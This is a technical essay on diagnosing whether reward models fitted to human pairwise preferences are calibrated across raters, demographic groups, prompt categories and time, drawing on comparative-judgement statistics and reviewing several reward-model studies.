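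A last-layer approximation freezes the rest of the network and treats its outputs as fixed features. This reduces the model to a logistic regression, whose posterior is much easier to sample. The approximation leaves out uncertainty about the features. For example, if the network never learned to represent caution, sampling the last layer's weights cannot add that feature.

Simulating every dataset from the same fitted probabilities takes the least compute, but it ignores parameter uncertainty and so makes the simulated range too narrow. Refitting the model to each simulated dataset would restore much of that uncertainty, but would require retraining the reward model hundreds of times.

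Zhou and Biyik compared several approximations on small networks for robot control. Their method tracks uncertainty in only 200 directions of the parameter space. It ran about five times as fast as the ensemble and over 40 times as fast as last-layer sampling, and had the lowest expected calibration error. They say it is unclear whether the method would work for reward models built on large language models.

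The choice of approximation often matters less for the spread between raters than for the overall mean. Suppose parameter uncertainty could shift the model's predicted probability for the longer answer by 0.02 in every pair. The mean residual over all 10,000 choices has a sampling error of 0.0045, so ignoring parameter uncertainty would make the simulated range for the overall mean far too narrow. But the shift moves all 200 raters' means by the same amount, so the spread between them doesn't change. Simulating from the fitted probabilities is therefore a reasonable first check of the spread, as long as the raters judged similar kinds of pairs.

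A pooled model's posterior describes uncertainty about one shared reward function, so its spread doesn't measure how much raters disagree. That uncertainty shrinks with more data, while the raters would go on disagreeing. In the 70/30 pool, a million choices would bring nearly every posterior draw, and nearly every ensemble member, close to 0.69. Zhou and Biyik describe their method as designed mainly for one annotator. When they tried labels from a crowd, none of the methods predicted the choices well, which they attribute to the mixture of preferences.

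### Using the same data twice

The main objection to posterior predictive checks is that they use the same choices to fit the model and to test it. Fitting pulls the model towards the data, so the observed statistic lies closer to the centre of the simulated range than it should. As a result, the p-values are conservative, meaning that they flag too few problems. When the model is right, fewer than 5% of them fall below 0.05.

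In the extreme case, the model can't fail the check. Training without a penalty on the weights makes the residuals cancel for every feature in the model's last layer. If the analyst then tests the overall mean residual oriented by one of those features, the real value is zero and the simulated values scatter evenly around zero, so the p-value is about 0.5 whatever the raters did. The total of 690 cautious choices is one such statistic.

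Wainer's results may show a milder form of this effect. Eight of the ten win counts fell inside the 50% intervals, when we would expect five. Ten counts are too few to prove anything, but the model had four free differences in strength to fit them with.

One reply is that the bias can hide a fault but is unlikely to create one, so a failed check is still evidence of a fault, while a passed check deserves less trust. The size of the bias also depends on the statistic. A pooled model has no parameters for individual raters, so fitting it does little to reduce the spread between them, and 0.12 against 0.063 remains strong evidence. If the model had a separate term for each rater's taste for length, the fit would reproduce most of the spread, and passing the check would be very weak evidence that the model is adequate.

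This reply is weaker for a large neural network, which can memorise its training data. When each pair has only one recorded choice, the network can learn a rater's decision as if it were a property of the two texts. The residuals then shrink for all raters, so they provide less evidence of disagreement.

A held-out check avoids the problem by fitting the model to one part of the data and testing it on another, as Gee and colleagues did with the later chess games. Huang and colleagues also tested on held-out comparisons and found that the Bradley–Terry model's loss was slightly lower on average than that of the raw win rates for each pair. For a reward model, the held-out part should again consist of whole prompts, and every rater should appear in both parts.

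Held-out checks can also raise false alarms of the kind described above, because networks are often overconfident on new pairs and simulating from overconfident probabilities makes the simulated spread too small. The analyst should therefore first correct the calibration slope on a separate portion of the data, and should also look at the correlation between halves.

A split predictive check turns the held-out check into a formal test. The analyst draws parameters from the posterior given one part of the data, simulates the other part, and computes the p-value on that second part. If the model is right and the first part is large enough to estimate its parameters precisely, about 5% of such p-values fall below 0.05. The result depends somewhat on where the data are split, so a divided version cuts the data into several blocks, runs a split check within each, and tests whether the resulting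 p-values are evenly distributed between 0 and 1.

Splitting the data reduces statistical power, but 200 raters still provide enough. With 25 held-out choices per rater, the simulated spreads centre on 0.089, with a standard deviation of about 0.0045. If the true standard deviation between raters were 0.10, the spread in the real data would be about 0.136, which is still ten simulated standard deviations above the centre.

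## Checks by rater

In comparative judgement, examiners read two pupils' scripts side by side and choose the better one instead of giving marks. British exam boards have used the method since 1996 to check whether their standards match. A Bradley–Terry model turns the choices into a quality score for each script. The score depends on how often a script won and which scripts it was compared with, as *Paired comparison methods* (2007) explains. *Comparative judgement for assessment* (Pollitt, 2012) traces the method to psychophysics and describes its results as extremely reliable.

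Researchers in this field usually call the formula a Rasch model. Rasch designed his model for tests, where a pupil's chance of answering a question correctly is a logistic function of the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty. The formula uses the same function for two scripts instead of a pupil and a question. Test designers have long used two statistics, infit and outfit, to find people whose answers don't fit the model, and both also work for raters.

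### Infit and outfit

Both statistics average a rater's squared residuals, but they weight them differently:

outfit = (1/n) × Σ (choice − p)² / (p(1 − p))

infit = Σ (choice − p)² / Σ p(1 − p)

The sums run over the rater's n choices. Outfit is the plain average of the squared standardised residuals. Infit gives more weight to pairs with predicted probabilities near 0.5. If the predicted probabilities are right, both should be close to 1. Squaring removes the sign, so neither statistic depends on which answer is called A.

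Suppose a rater judged 49 pairs for which the model gave A a probability of 0.7, and chose A on 34 of them, almost exactly as predicted. On a fiftieth pair, the model gave A a probability of 0.99 and the rater chose B. That choice has a squared standardised residual of 99, which raises the outfit from 1.01 to 2.97 but the infit only to 1.11. Outfit is therefore good at detecting a rare blunder or a mislabelled pair, while infit is better for describing a rater's usual behaviour.

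In the 70/30 pool of cautious and bold raters, the expected infit is 0.63 for a cautious rater and 1.87 for a bold one. A rater who chose at random would have an infit of about 1.34, so a high value can mean carelessness as well as a different taste. Cautious raters pick the cautious answer more often than the model predicts, so their low infit is also a sign of mismatch, even though it can look like good behaviour.

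Some algebra shows what infit can't detect. For a single choice,

(choice − p)² = p(1 − p) + (choice − p)(1 − 2p)

Adding this up over a rater's choices gives

infit = 1 + Σ (choice − p)(1 − 2p) / Σ p(1 − p)

If A is the model's favourite, 1 − 2p is zero or negative, so infit rises above 1 when the rater chooses the favourite less often than predicted. Infit is therefore a version of the mean residual oriented towards the favourite, with the sign reversed and more weight on confident predictions. It has the same weakness. In the earlier example of raters split evenly over length, every prediction is 0.5, so 1 − 2p is zero and every rater has an infit of 1, although the model is wrong about all of them.

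### Examiners who don't fit

In *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays on flood management. The judges made 3,519 comparisons, about 153 each. After three opening rounds, software paired essays of similar estimated quality. Whitehouse and Pollitt reported infit but not outfit, because earlier work had found other misfit statistics erratic when software chooses pairs this way.

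The judges' infit averaged 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.18. One judge was more than two standard deviations above the mean (above about 1.15), and three more were more than one above it. Whitehouse and Pollitt concluded that these four were applying different criteria from their colleagues. That may be true of the judge with the highest infit, but about 16% of any normally distributed group is more than one standard deviation above the mean. In a panel of 23, that is three or four judges, even if they all use the same criteria.

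There was some evidence of a cause. Judges who taught only GCSE, the exam that English pupils usually take at 16, had an average infit of 1.19. The essays came from a more advanced course, and judges who taught only at that level averaged 0.67. However, only two of the 23 judges had no recent experience teaching at the higher level. Slower judges also tended to have higher infit, with a correlation of 0.60. One exception took a median of almost 500 seconds per pair but fitted the model well. This judge was an experienced examiner who was also using the essays to critique the exam's objectives.

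No single infit threshold suits every task. No More Marking, which runs comparative judgement for schools, warns that infit is sensitive to the material, the number of judges and the number of decisions each one makes. Its data suggest a threshold of 2.18 for short primary-school texts when a judge makes 20 decisions or fewer, but 1.29 for longer secondary-school texts when a judge makes more. For a reward model, the analyst can instead set a threshold for each rater by simulating choices on the pairs that rater judged. With 50 pairs, each with a predicted probability of 0.7, the infit of a rater who fits the model perfectly has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.12.

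A misfitting examiner isn't necessarily wrong. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022) examines the common arguments that people are better at comparing than at judging in isolation and that the procedure distils the collective view of experts. It objects that the literature treats the underlying psychology superficially. If the scale is the judges' collective view, infit measures distance from that view, and a majority can share a mistake. In the geography study, the scale correlated at only 0.63 with the essays' marks in the real exam.

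Exam boards have a reason to want judges to agree, since pupils deserve the same result whoever reads their work. Whitehouse and Pollitt suggest giving a misfitting judge feedback, removing the judge from the session, or having others repeat the judge's comparisons. With preference data, however, removing misfitting raters could remove the minority whose tastes the pooled model already gets wrong.

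### Neighbourhoods in Dar es Salaam

In *The Bayesian Spatial Bradley-Terry Model*, Seymour, Sirl and colleagues (2020) read the choices of the raters their model fitted worst. They had asked residents of Dar es Salaam, Tanzania's largest city, which of two neighbourhoods was better off, and collected 75,078 comparisons of 452 neighbourhoods from 224 people. Their Bradley–Terry model also assumes that adjacent neighbourhoods tend to be similarly well off.

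To check whether people had done the task faithfully, the researchers gave each one a score modelled on the chi-square statistic:

score = (1/n) × Σ (choice − p)² / p

This resembles outfit, but it divides by p instead of p(1 − p), so the result depends on which neighbourhood comes first in the formula. If someone picks a neighbourhood that had a 10% chance of winning, the choice adds 8.1 to the sum if that neighbourhood comes first and 0.9 if it comes second. An ordinary chi-square statistic would include both terms, and their total of 9 is the squared standardised residual. Outfit or infit would be a better choice for anyone copying this check.

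Most people had similar misfit scores. Seymour and colleagues examined the choices of the five people with the worst scores and found them largely consistent with the consensus. They had already excluded another person, whose more than 2,000 comparisons looked spurious. In any group of 224 people, five will have the worst scores, so being near the top of a misfit list is only a reason to look at someone's choices.

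The same data contain a disagreement that these scores didn't reveal. Seymour and colleagues fitted a second model that allowed men's and women's opinions of each neighbourhood to differ. The opinions were very similar overall, but women considered Hananasif, an inner-city area near the business district, much more deprived than men did. Women also saw other central areas as more deprived, and several outer areas as less deprived. Seymour and colleagues suggest that women may feel less safe in the centre or find fewer opportunities there. A woman who made 200 comparisons across the city would have judged Hananasif only a few times, so this difference would barely affect her total score. Finding it required splitting the choices by both gender and neighbourhood.

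### A separate rating scale for each person

*PEBS* (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage) addresses misfit by keeping the pooled reward model and adjusting its output for each rater. It is a workshop paper by a single author, Arnav Raj of the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, so its numbers need confirmation from other researchers.

The main test uses PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models and rated the answers from 0 to 100. Each person has a stable identifier across conversations. Raj trained a pooled reward model on 26,876 pairs from 1,391 of them, and it chose the preferred answer in 64% of pairs from people it had not seen in training. He then took the 1,394 people with at least six usable ratings and fitted a line for each:

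rating = α × reward + β + noise

The slope α is how many points a person's rating rises for each extra unit of reward. The offset β is the rating the person would give an answer with zero reward. Someone generous to every answer has a high offset, and someone who uses only the middle of the scale has a low slope.

A line fitted to six ratings is unreliable. *PEBS* therefore applies shrinkage, combining each person's own estimate with the estimate for the whole pool:

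adjusted estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × pooled estimate

w = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values between people, and V is the sampling variance of this person's own estimate. The estimate of τ² is the variance of the fitted values across people minus the average V, or zero if the result is negative. If people hardly differ, or if someone has given few ratings, w is small and the adjusted estimate stays close to the pooled one.

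For the offsets in PRISM, τ² is about 116 and V is roughly 552 divided by the number of ratings. A rater with six ratings has a V of 92 and a weight of 0.56. If their own offset is 20 points above the pool's, their adjusted offset is 11 points above it. With 50 ratings, the same rater would have a weight of 0.91 and an adjusted offset 18 points above the pool's.

With one line fitted for everyone, Raj found a root-mean-square error of 25.5 points in predicting held-out ratings.

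| Adjustment for each person | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|
| Own slope and offset, no shrinkage | 7.02% |
| Slope and offset with shrinkage | 8.58% |
| Offset only, with shrinkage | 7.46% |
| Slope only, with shrinkage | 0.74% |

The reduction was 7.55% when Raj fitted the lines to each person's earlier ratings and tested them on the later ones, and 5.88% when he held out whole conversations. Most of the individual differences therefore lasted at least as long as the data collection. On PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings by 100 people, the reduction was 9.66%.

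The method made predictions worse for 28% of the people in PRISM. With three ratings per person, it was worse on average than no adjustment, but it became useful from five ratings onwards. *PEBS* also warns that shrinkage can hide a truly unusual person who has given few ratings, and recommends checking minority raters separately when they matter to a decision.

### From ratings to choices

Nearly all the gain in PRISM comes from the offsets. It even remains when the rewards are shuffled so that they no longer belong to the right answers, because some people give higher ratings than others whatever they are reading. This helps to predict a rating, but it can't help to predict a choice between two answers by the same person. Subtracting one predicted rating from the other removes the offset:

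(α × r_A + β) − (α × r_B + β) = α × (r_A − r_B)

Only the slope α is left. If it is positive, α × (r_A − r_B) has the same sign as r_A − r_B, so the answer with the higher reward keeps the higher predicted rating. *PEBS* states as a proposition that an adjustment with positive slopes never changes the order of any list of answers, and so can't change accuracy on pairs. In the experiment, accuracy was 68.34% both before and after the adjustment. One person had a slightly negative slope, but this didn't change the result.

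A positive slope therefore can't represent a rater whose preferences are the opposite of the pool's. In the 70/30 pool, a positive slope fits the bold camp best as it approaches zero, which lowers the camp's log loss from 1.01 to about 0.69. A model that used the camp's real preferences would get 0.50. Shrinking the slope makes the model less confident about these raters without changing which answer it predicts they prefer.

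The same proposition casts doubt on another of the paper's results. Raj relabelled preference pairs using the adjusted rewards and trained new language models on them, and accuracy on pairs from unseen people rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. But if the adjustment preserves the order of the answers, the unadjusted rewards would have given the same labels. The improvement seems more likely to come from replacing noisy human choices with the reward model's than from correcting for individual raters.

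*PEBS* reports that average log loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, although the median change was close to zero, so a minority of pairs improved a lot. The paper attributes this to people with unusual offsets, but offsets cancel within each pair, so the explanation can't be right as it stands. Unusual offsets could be a sign of unusual slopes, but the paper reports a correlation of only 0.09 between the two.

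A more plausible explanation is that lower slopes made a few wrong predictions less confident, which would improve the mean and leave the median unchanged. The paper doesn't explain how it converted differences on a 100-point scale into log-odds, which could matter a great deal. A difference of ten points, used directly as log-odds, would mean a probability of 0.99995, and a single wrong prediction that confident adds 10 to the total loss.

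Even rating slopes don't transfer directly to choices, because choices depend on the slope relative to the noise. Suppose one person rates a good answer 80 and a poor one 20, while another rates the same answers 55 and 45. The second person has a much lower slope, but if the noise in their ratings is smaller in the same proportion, both people will choose the good answer equally often. A developer who used rating slopes to calibrate choices would wrongly treat the second person as indecisive. Estimating the calibration slope b from the choices themselves is safer.

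The evidence from comparisons is also weaker. *PEBS* includes a formula that uses a small pilot sample to forecast the reduction in error, and its forecasts were within 0.2 percentage points of the actual reduction on four rating datasets. On MultiPref, where people compare two answers on a five-point scale, it forecast a reduction of 17.96%, but the actual reduction was 0.47%. Raj attributes the discrepancy to five-point answers violating the formula's assumption of normal distributions. Comparisons also have no general rater generosity to correct, which may have limited the actual reduction but wouldn't explain such a high forecast.

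The shrinkage formula does apply to choices, since it works for any quantity that can be estimated for each rater. In the earlier example of 200 raters with 50 choices each, the raters' mean residuals towards longer answers had a true variance of about 0.0104, and chance added a variance V of 0.0040. The weight is 0.0104/0.0144, or 0.72. A rater with an observed mean residual of +0.21 therefore gets an adjusted value of +0.15. If the rater had made only ten choices, V would be 0.020, the weight 0.34 and the adjusted value +0.07.

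These adjusted values predict raters' future choices better, and they stop the raters with the shortest records from filling both ends of the list. To decide whether a rater is unusual, however, the analyst should use the unadjusted residual with its standard error. If 190 of the 200 raters fit the model and ten have extreme preferences, the adjustment still pulls the ten towards the others, which makes them harder to detect.

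### Individuals and demographic groups

Many datasets record people's age or country but contain too few choices per person for individual estimates. Correcting by group would be a useful alternative if people in the same group used the scale in the same way. *PEBS* tested this on PRISM by comparing slopes and offsets across age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. After correction for multiple tests, the only remaining relationship was between gender and offsets, with gender explaining 1.8% of the variance (η² = 0.018). Offsets cancel within pairs, so even this effect would not show up in choices.

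In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) reach an apparently opposite conclusion from the same dataset. They tested nine public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. For each prompt, they turned a participant's ratings of several answers into pairs and checked whether the reward model ranked each pair the same way. A group's agreement rate is the share of its pairs on which the model and the participant agree. The gap for an attribute, such as religion, is the difference between the highest and lowest group agreement rates.

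The table gives the smallest and largest gaps among the nine models, in percentage points, and the number of models with a significant difference between groups (chi-squared test, 5% level).

| Attribute | Smallest gap | Largest gap | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 | 4 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 | 9 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 | 8 |
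| Marital status | 2.0 | 7.3 | 7 |
| Education | 2.5 | 6.0 | 2 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 | 4 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 | 8 |
| Employment status | 1.3 | 5.3 | 8 |

Li, Fang and colleagues single out religion, ethnicity and location as the most important attributes. But the size of a gap isn't a good guide to the strength of the evidence. One model had a 10.1-point gap for religion that was not statistically significant (p = 0.22), while another had a highly significant 4.4-point gap for age. The difference between the highest and lowest rates tends to be inflated when an attribute has many small groups, as does the largest calibration error across subgroups.

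The chi-squared test wrongly treats every pair as an independent observation, even though each participant supplies many. Suppose a group has 100 people with 40 pairs each and an agreement rate of 62%. Treating the 4,000 pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. If people's true agreement rates vary with a standard deviation of 8 points, the correct standard error is 1.1 points. The audit's p-values, some below 10⁻¹⁵, are therefore probably too small, though this is unlikely to account for the strongest results.

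Ties could also distort the comparison. The audit treats equal ratings for two answers as a preference for the second. The reward model will agree with that preference about half the time, so a group that often gives equal ratings will have a lower agreement rate, whatever its members like.

The two papers mostly measure different things. The audit measures agreement on order, while the slopes and offsets in *PEBS* describe the scale on which people give ratings. Changing the scale doesn't affect agreement on order, as the proposition about positive slopes shows. *PEBS* also didn't include religion or ethnicity, two of the three attributes that stand out in the audit.

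Both studies tested location, and those results are harder to reconcile. Raj tested a model trained on PRISM, whereas the audit tested models that other developers had trained for general use, and those models may have learned less about preferences in some regions. The unit of analysis differs too. Raj compared people, and with a few hundred people per region, a small difference in average slope is hard to detect because individuals differ much more. A test on tens of thousands of pairs can detect a difference of a few points, even if it explains very little about any one person.

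Agreement rates alone don't show whether the model is calibrated for each group either. In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts, so different groups judged different answers. Suppose one group happened to receive answers of more equal quality, so the model's average confidence in its favourite is 60% on that group's pairs and 70% on the other's. If the groups agree with the model 60% and 70% of the time, their agreement rates differ by ten points, but the model is calibrated on average for both. Two groups could also both agree 65% of the time while the model's average confidence is 65% for one and 80% for the other. The second group would then choose the favourite 15 points less often than the model predicted, a mean residual of −0.15, even though the agreement rates are equal.

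Li, Fang and colleagues also had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group might, then compared the rewards. Answers from a non-religious viewpoint received an average reward of −6.33, and those from a Buddhist viewpoint −7.23. No Buddhist chose between these answers, so the comparison shows only how reward models score an imitation of a group. Training two reward models to score such answers more equally reduced their average agreement gaps. One model's gap fell from 5.5 points to 3.1, but its score on a standard test of chat answers also fell, from 91.6 to 81.8.

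An analyst looking for hidden context associated with a demographic group would do better to start from the raters' choices. For each rater, the analyst can compute the mean residual towards the response the model favours and towards attributes such as length or caution, then compare these means between groups, counting each rater once. The first mean allows for differences in how hard the pairs were, and the others can pick up tastes that agreement rates miss. The analyst should also report the variation within each group, because a correction by group can't remove it.

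## Checks by prompt category

A pooled reward model receives the prompt as input but not the rater's identity. If raters choose the more cautious answer 90% of the time on medical prompts and 60% of the time on travel prompts, the model can learn both rates because the wording shows which kind of prompt it is. It can't learn separate rates for two raters who disagree about the same pair. A mismatch by category therefore usually means that training was imperfect, while a mismatch by rater can remain even after perfect training.

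### Errors that cancel between categories

Suppose a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.75 in 1,000 pairs, half with safety prompts and half with coding prompts.

| Prompts | Pairs | Predicted | Raters chose the favourite | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 500 | 0.75 | 325 times (65%) | −0.10 |
| Coding | 500 | 0.75 | 425 times (85%) | +0.10 |
| Both | 1,000 | 0.75 | 750 times (75%) | 0 |

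When the model predicts 0.75, it is 0.10 too confident on safety prompts and 0.10 too cautious on coding prompts. These errors cancel in a reliability diagram for all the pairs, so the point lies exactly on the diagonal. The standard error for 500 pairs is 0.019, so neither gap is plausibly due to chance. The gaps can arise even if the raters don't disagree with one another, and a better-trained model would predict 0.65 for the safety pairs and 0.85 for the coding pairs.

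Here too, the mean residual depends on which response in each pair is labelled A. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, computes calibration errors on a test set that contains every pair in both orders. That suits a reliability diagram, but each pair's two residuals cancel, so the mean residual is zero in every category regardless of what the raters chose. The table avoids this by always labelling the response the model favours as A.

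This check also requires sorting the prompts by category. *CHARM* (2025), a method for correcting reward models, used GPT-5 to sort prompts into six types, including creative writing, code generation and factual questions. Sorting errors can make the gaps look smaller than they are. If a tenth of the prompts in each row of the table belonged in the other row, the measured gaps would shrink from 0.10 to 0.08.

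A reward model can pass the check on a category because its errors there cancel out. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, studied a predictor of whether a language model's answer is correct, after calibrating it within each topic. For computer-security answers with a predicted confidence of 70–80%, the average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% were correct. But when the language model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the rest, although the predictor gave both groups about 76%. Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on the recorded reasoning to the calibration, which reduced the mean squared error by 4.5–15.0% on four benchmarks. A reward model that passes on coding prompts could likewise be overconfident about debugging and underconfident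 about short scripts.

### Ordinary causes

Training without a penalty makes the residuals cancel for every feature in the model's last layer, so a gap in a category that the features can distinguish shouldn't remain on the training data. If a gap does appear, several ordinary explanations are worth checking before hidden context.

A penalty on large weights distorts predictions most for rare categories, because a rare category contributes little to the average loss but its weights are penalized as much as any others. Suppose a single weight w sets the reward difference on a category's pairs, raters choose the more popular response 80% of the time, and the penalty is (λ/2)w² with λ = 0.001. The best-fitting prediction is 79.7% if the category makes up half of the training data, but 71% if it makes up 1%.

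Comparing several sets of pairs helps to separate the causes of a gap. A penalty or too few training steps leaves a gap on the training pairs as well, usually because the model is underconfident. An overfitted model fits the training pairs well but is overconfident on held-out ones. If the model fits held-out prompts from the original collection but not newly collected ones, the prompts have probably changed, for example from beginners' exercises to bugs in large programs. A gap due to scarce data should shrink as the developer adds pairs.

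The way a dataset stores its labels can also create a gap. If five raters each choose A with probability 0.7, the majority chooses A 84% of the time. A model that correctly predicts 0.7 for individual raters will look underconfident in any category where the dataset keeps only majority votes.

### Instructions that the text doesn't show

Hidden context arises when raters followed different rules and the text doesn't show which. Suppose a developer collects medical pairs in two equal batches. In each pair, answer A tells the user to see a doctor and answer B addresses the question directly. The instructions for the first batch stress caution, and its raters choose A 80% of the time. The instructions for the second stress completeness, and its raters choose A 30% of the time. The best single prediction of the probability that a rater chooses A is 0.55.

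On new pairs from the same mixture, raters choose A 55% of the time, so medical prompts look perfectly calibrated. If raters label all the new pairs under the second set of instructions, the mean residual is −0.25. The category check therefore detects this conflict only when the mixture changes between training and testing. Otherwise the analyst has to split the category by batch to detect it.

Rules that differ between categories are less of a problem. If every safety prompt came with one set of instructions and every coding prompt with another, you could tell from the prompt which rule applied. The difficulty is with prompts that could have come with either set, such as the question about getting into a locked flat.

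### Helpfulness and harmlessness in 2022

Anthropic's researchers reported an early comparison of this kind in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained one model on helpfulness choices alone and another on a mixture of about 96,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness choices. For each model, they plotted accuracy against the difference in reward and compared it with the Bradley–Terry curve, which predicts 73% accuracy at a difference of 1. They described the helpfulness model as "very well calibrated" and the mixed model as "slightly under-confident". They judged this from the two plots and tested each model on its own kind of data, so the test pairs differed as well as the training pairs.

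The two conflicting instructions probably don't explain the problem, because the prompts gave a good indication of which instructions applied. The instructions did conflict, since models trained on only one kind of choice did much worse than chance on the other. But a detector that the researchers built from a language model's internal activations on helpfulness prompts alone could usually tell the two kinds of prompt apart. It rated a random harmlessness prompt as stranger than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time (an AUROC of about 0.85). With ten harmful examples to learn from, its AUROC rose to 0.94.

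Large models also performed well when trained on the mixture. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times the weight in the training loss, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for their smallest model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5% for the largest (52 billion).

Even if the text revealed nothing about the instructions, conflict alone wouldn't make a model underconfident on the same mixture, because the errors on the two kinds of choices would cancel, as they do for the cautious and bold camps. Incomplete fitting seems a likelier cause of the slight underconfidence, especially since the researchers typically trained for a single pass through the data. The plots aren't enough to confirm this.

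A better test keeps the test pairs fixed and changes only the training data. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) did this with the same two kinds of choices in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*. They trained their mixed models on five datasets, which also covered general chat, answers based on web searches, and summaries. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

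| Base model | Test choices | Trained on that dataset only | Trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | Helpful | 0.0160 | 0.0171 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Harmless | 0.0213 | 0.0183 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Helpful | 0.0191 | 0.0147 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Harmless | 0.0057 | 0.0143 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Helpful | 0.0081 | 0.0182 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Harmless | 0.0225 | 0.0386 |

Mixing made calibration worse in four of the six comparisons, but most of these differences are too small to interpret. With about 2,300 pairs in each test set, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.011 to 0.017, give or take 0.006, if its predictions were spread evenly over two to five bins. Only the ECE of 0.0386 is clearly too large to be due to chance.

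Zeng and colleagues attribute the errors to extreme rewards, but that may not explain the ECE of 0.0386. Even the mixed model's unusually large correct reward differences on those pairs averaged only 1.21, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.77, and the model was right on 72.7% of the pairs overall. The ECE has no sign, so it can't show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident, or whether its errors on helpfulness and harmlessness went in opposite directions, as one would expect from conflicting instructions.

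### Recent measurements

More recent work has measured reward models' calibration, but not separately for each domain. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports one ECE per model for the whole of RewardBench, a public test of reward models. Its best model reached 5.2%, compared with 26.7% for the baseline. A single figure could hide gaps like those in the safety and coding example. It also doesn't measure calibration on pairwise choices, because the labels were three grades of answer quality (bad, normal and good).

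*DualEval* (2026), which estimates the abilities of language models and the difficulty of test questions together, does give results by domain. It held out a random 20% of the data and repeated this three times. For predictions of whether a model answers a question correctly, the ECE was 0.04–0.07 across coding, mathematics and miscellaneous questions. For pairs of answers, the ECE was 0.01–0.03, but this was measured against probabilities that the researchers computed from scores, not against human choices. When they rounded each probability to a win or a loss, the ECE rose to 0.07–0.16. *DualEval* attributes this to the rounding, which makes a correct prediction of 0.6 look too cautious, much as majority votes do.

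Thies and colleagues ranked reward models by ECE and checked how well this ranking matched the ranking by accuracy in each category of RewardBench 2. The match was closest for safety and for staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. They suggest that a small slip in mathematics can ruin an answer, which makes confidence a poorer guide to correctness. This is plausible, but the comparison uses a single ECE for each model, so it doesn't show that any model is badly calibrated on mathematics.

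To measure calibration by category, a developer needs human choices on held-out prompts from each category, the model's predicted probabilities and the number of pairs. Reporting the mean residual towards the model's favoured response alongside the expected calibration error (ECE) would show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on average in each category.

### Crossing category with rater

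A rater can agree with the model on most subjects and disagree on one. In an invented example, for every pair, the model predicts a 0.70 chance that the rater picks response A. Coding prompts make up 90% of each rater's work and political prompts 10%. In the political pairs, A presents both sides of a question and B takes a position. Group 1 makes 80% of the choices, and Group 2 makes the rest. Group 1 picks A in 80% of the political pairs, while Group 2 picks A in 30%. Both groups pick A in 70% of the coding pairs.

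| Mean residual | Coding | Political | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| Group 2 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| Both groups | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The check by category shows no misfit, because every entry in the bottom row is zero. The check by rater shows very little. A Group 2 rater with 200 choices has a mean residual of −0.04, which is only 1.2 standard errors from zero. But the mean residual for that rater's 20 political choices is −0.40, almost four standard errors from zero.

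The analyst doesn't need to know the groups in advance. With 200 raters who each judged 20 political pairs, chance alone would give their mean residuals a spread of about 0.10, but the actual spread here would be about 0.22. On coding prompts, the actual and expected spreads would both be about 0.03. The analyst can therefore compare the actual spread with its simulated value in each category to find which subjects divide the raters, then look at individual raters in those categories only.

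Misfit in one category may also mean that a rater doesn't know the subject. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model raters who judge a pair carefully with some probability and otherwise toss a coin. If η is the share of careful judgements and p the probability that a careful rater chooses A, then

P(A chosen) = η × p + (1 − η) × 0.5

Guessing can only pull a rate towards 50%, so with p = 0.70 this formula can't explain why Group 2 chose A in only 30% of the political pairs. It could have explained a rate of 55%, with η = 0.25. Either those raters are choosing the other answer on purpose, or they saw different political prompts from everyone else, which can happen when raters write their own.

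### What recalibrating by category repairs

In the safety and coding example, a developer can close both gaps by multiplying the reward differences by 0.56 on safety prompts and by 1.58 on coding prompts. The predictions become 0.65 and 0.85, and the average log loss falls from 0.562 to 0.535. The larger reward differences give coding prompts more influence when the developer tunes the language model, unless the tuning method rescales the rewards for each prompt.

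Like the positive slopes in *PEBS*, these multipliers don't change which response the model ranks higher. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, show this by applying temperature scaling, which divides all the log-odds by one number, to Gemma-2-9B, a language model acting as a judge. They compared the judge's predictions with choices another AI model made while playing various personas. Scaling lowered the ECE from 0.129 to 0.083, while agreement with the majority stayed at 80.7%. Retraining the judge to match the distribution of choices raised agreement to 87.1%.

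A correction can change which answer the reward model prefers if it adds to one answer's reward. *CHARM* adds an offset to the rewards of one language model's answers to match that model's standing on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers. Using a separate offset for each of the six prompt types raised the score on RM-Bench, another test of reward models, by 0.9 points.

None of these corrections would help with the political prompts. The mean residual there is already zero, so recalibrating by category leaves the prediction at 0.70 and the two groups still 0.50 apart.

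## Checks over time

Suppose a developer leaves a reward model unchanged for six months while raters keep judging new pairs. In January, the mean residual towards the longer answer is zero. By June it is +0.10, so raters choose the longer answer ten more times per hundred pairs than the model predicts. The same raters may have come to like longer answers, different raters may be doing the work, or the developer may have rewritten the instructions. The prompts and answers may instead have changed in a way the model handles badly.

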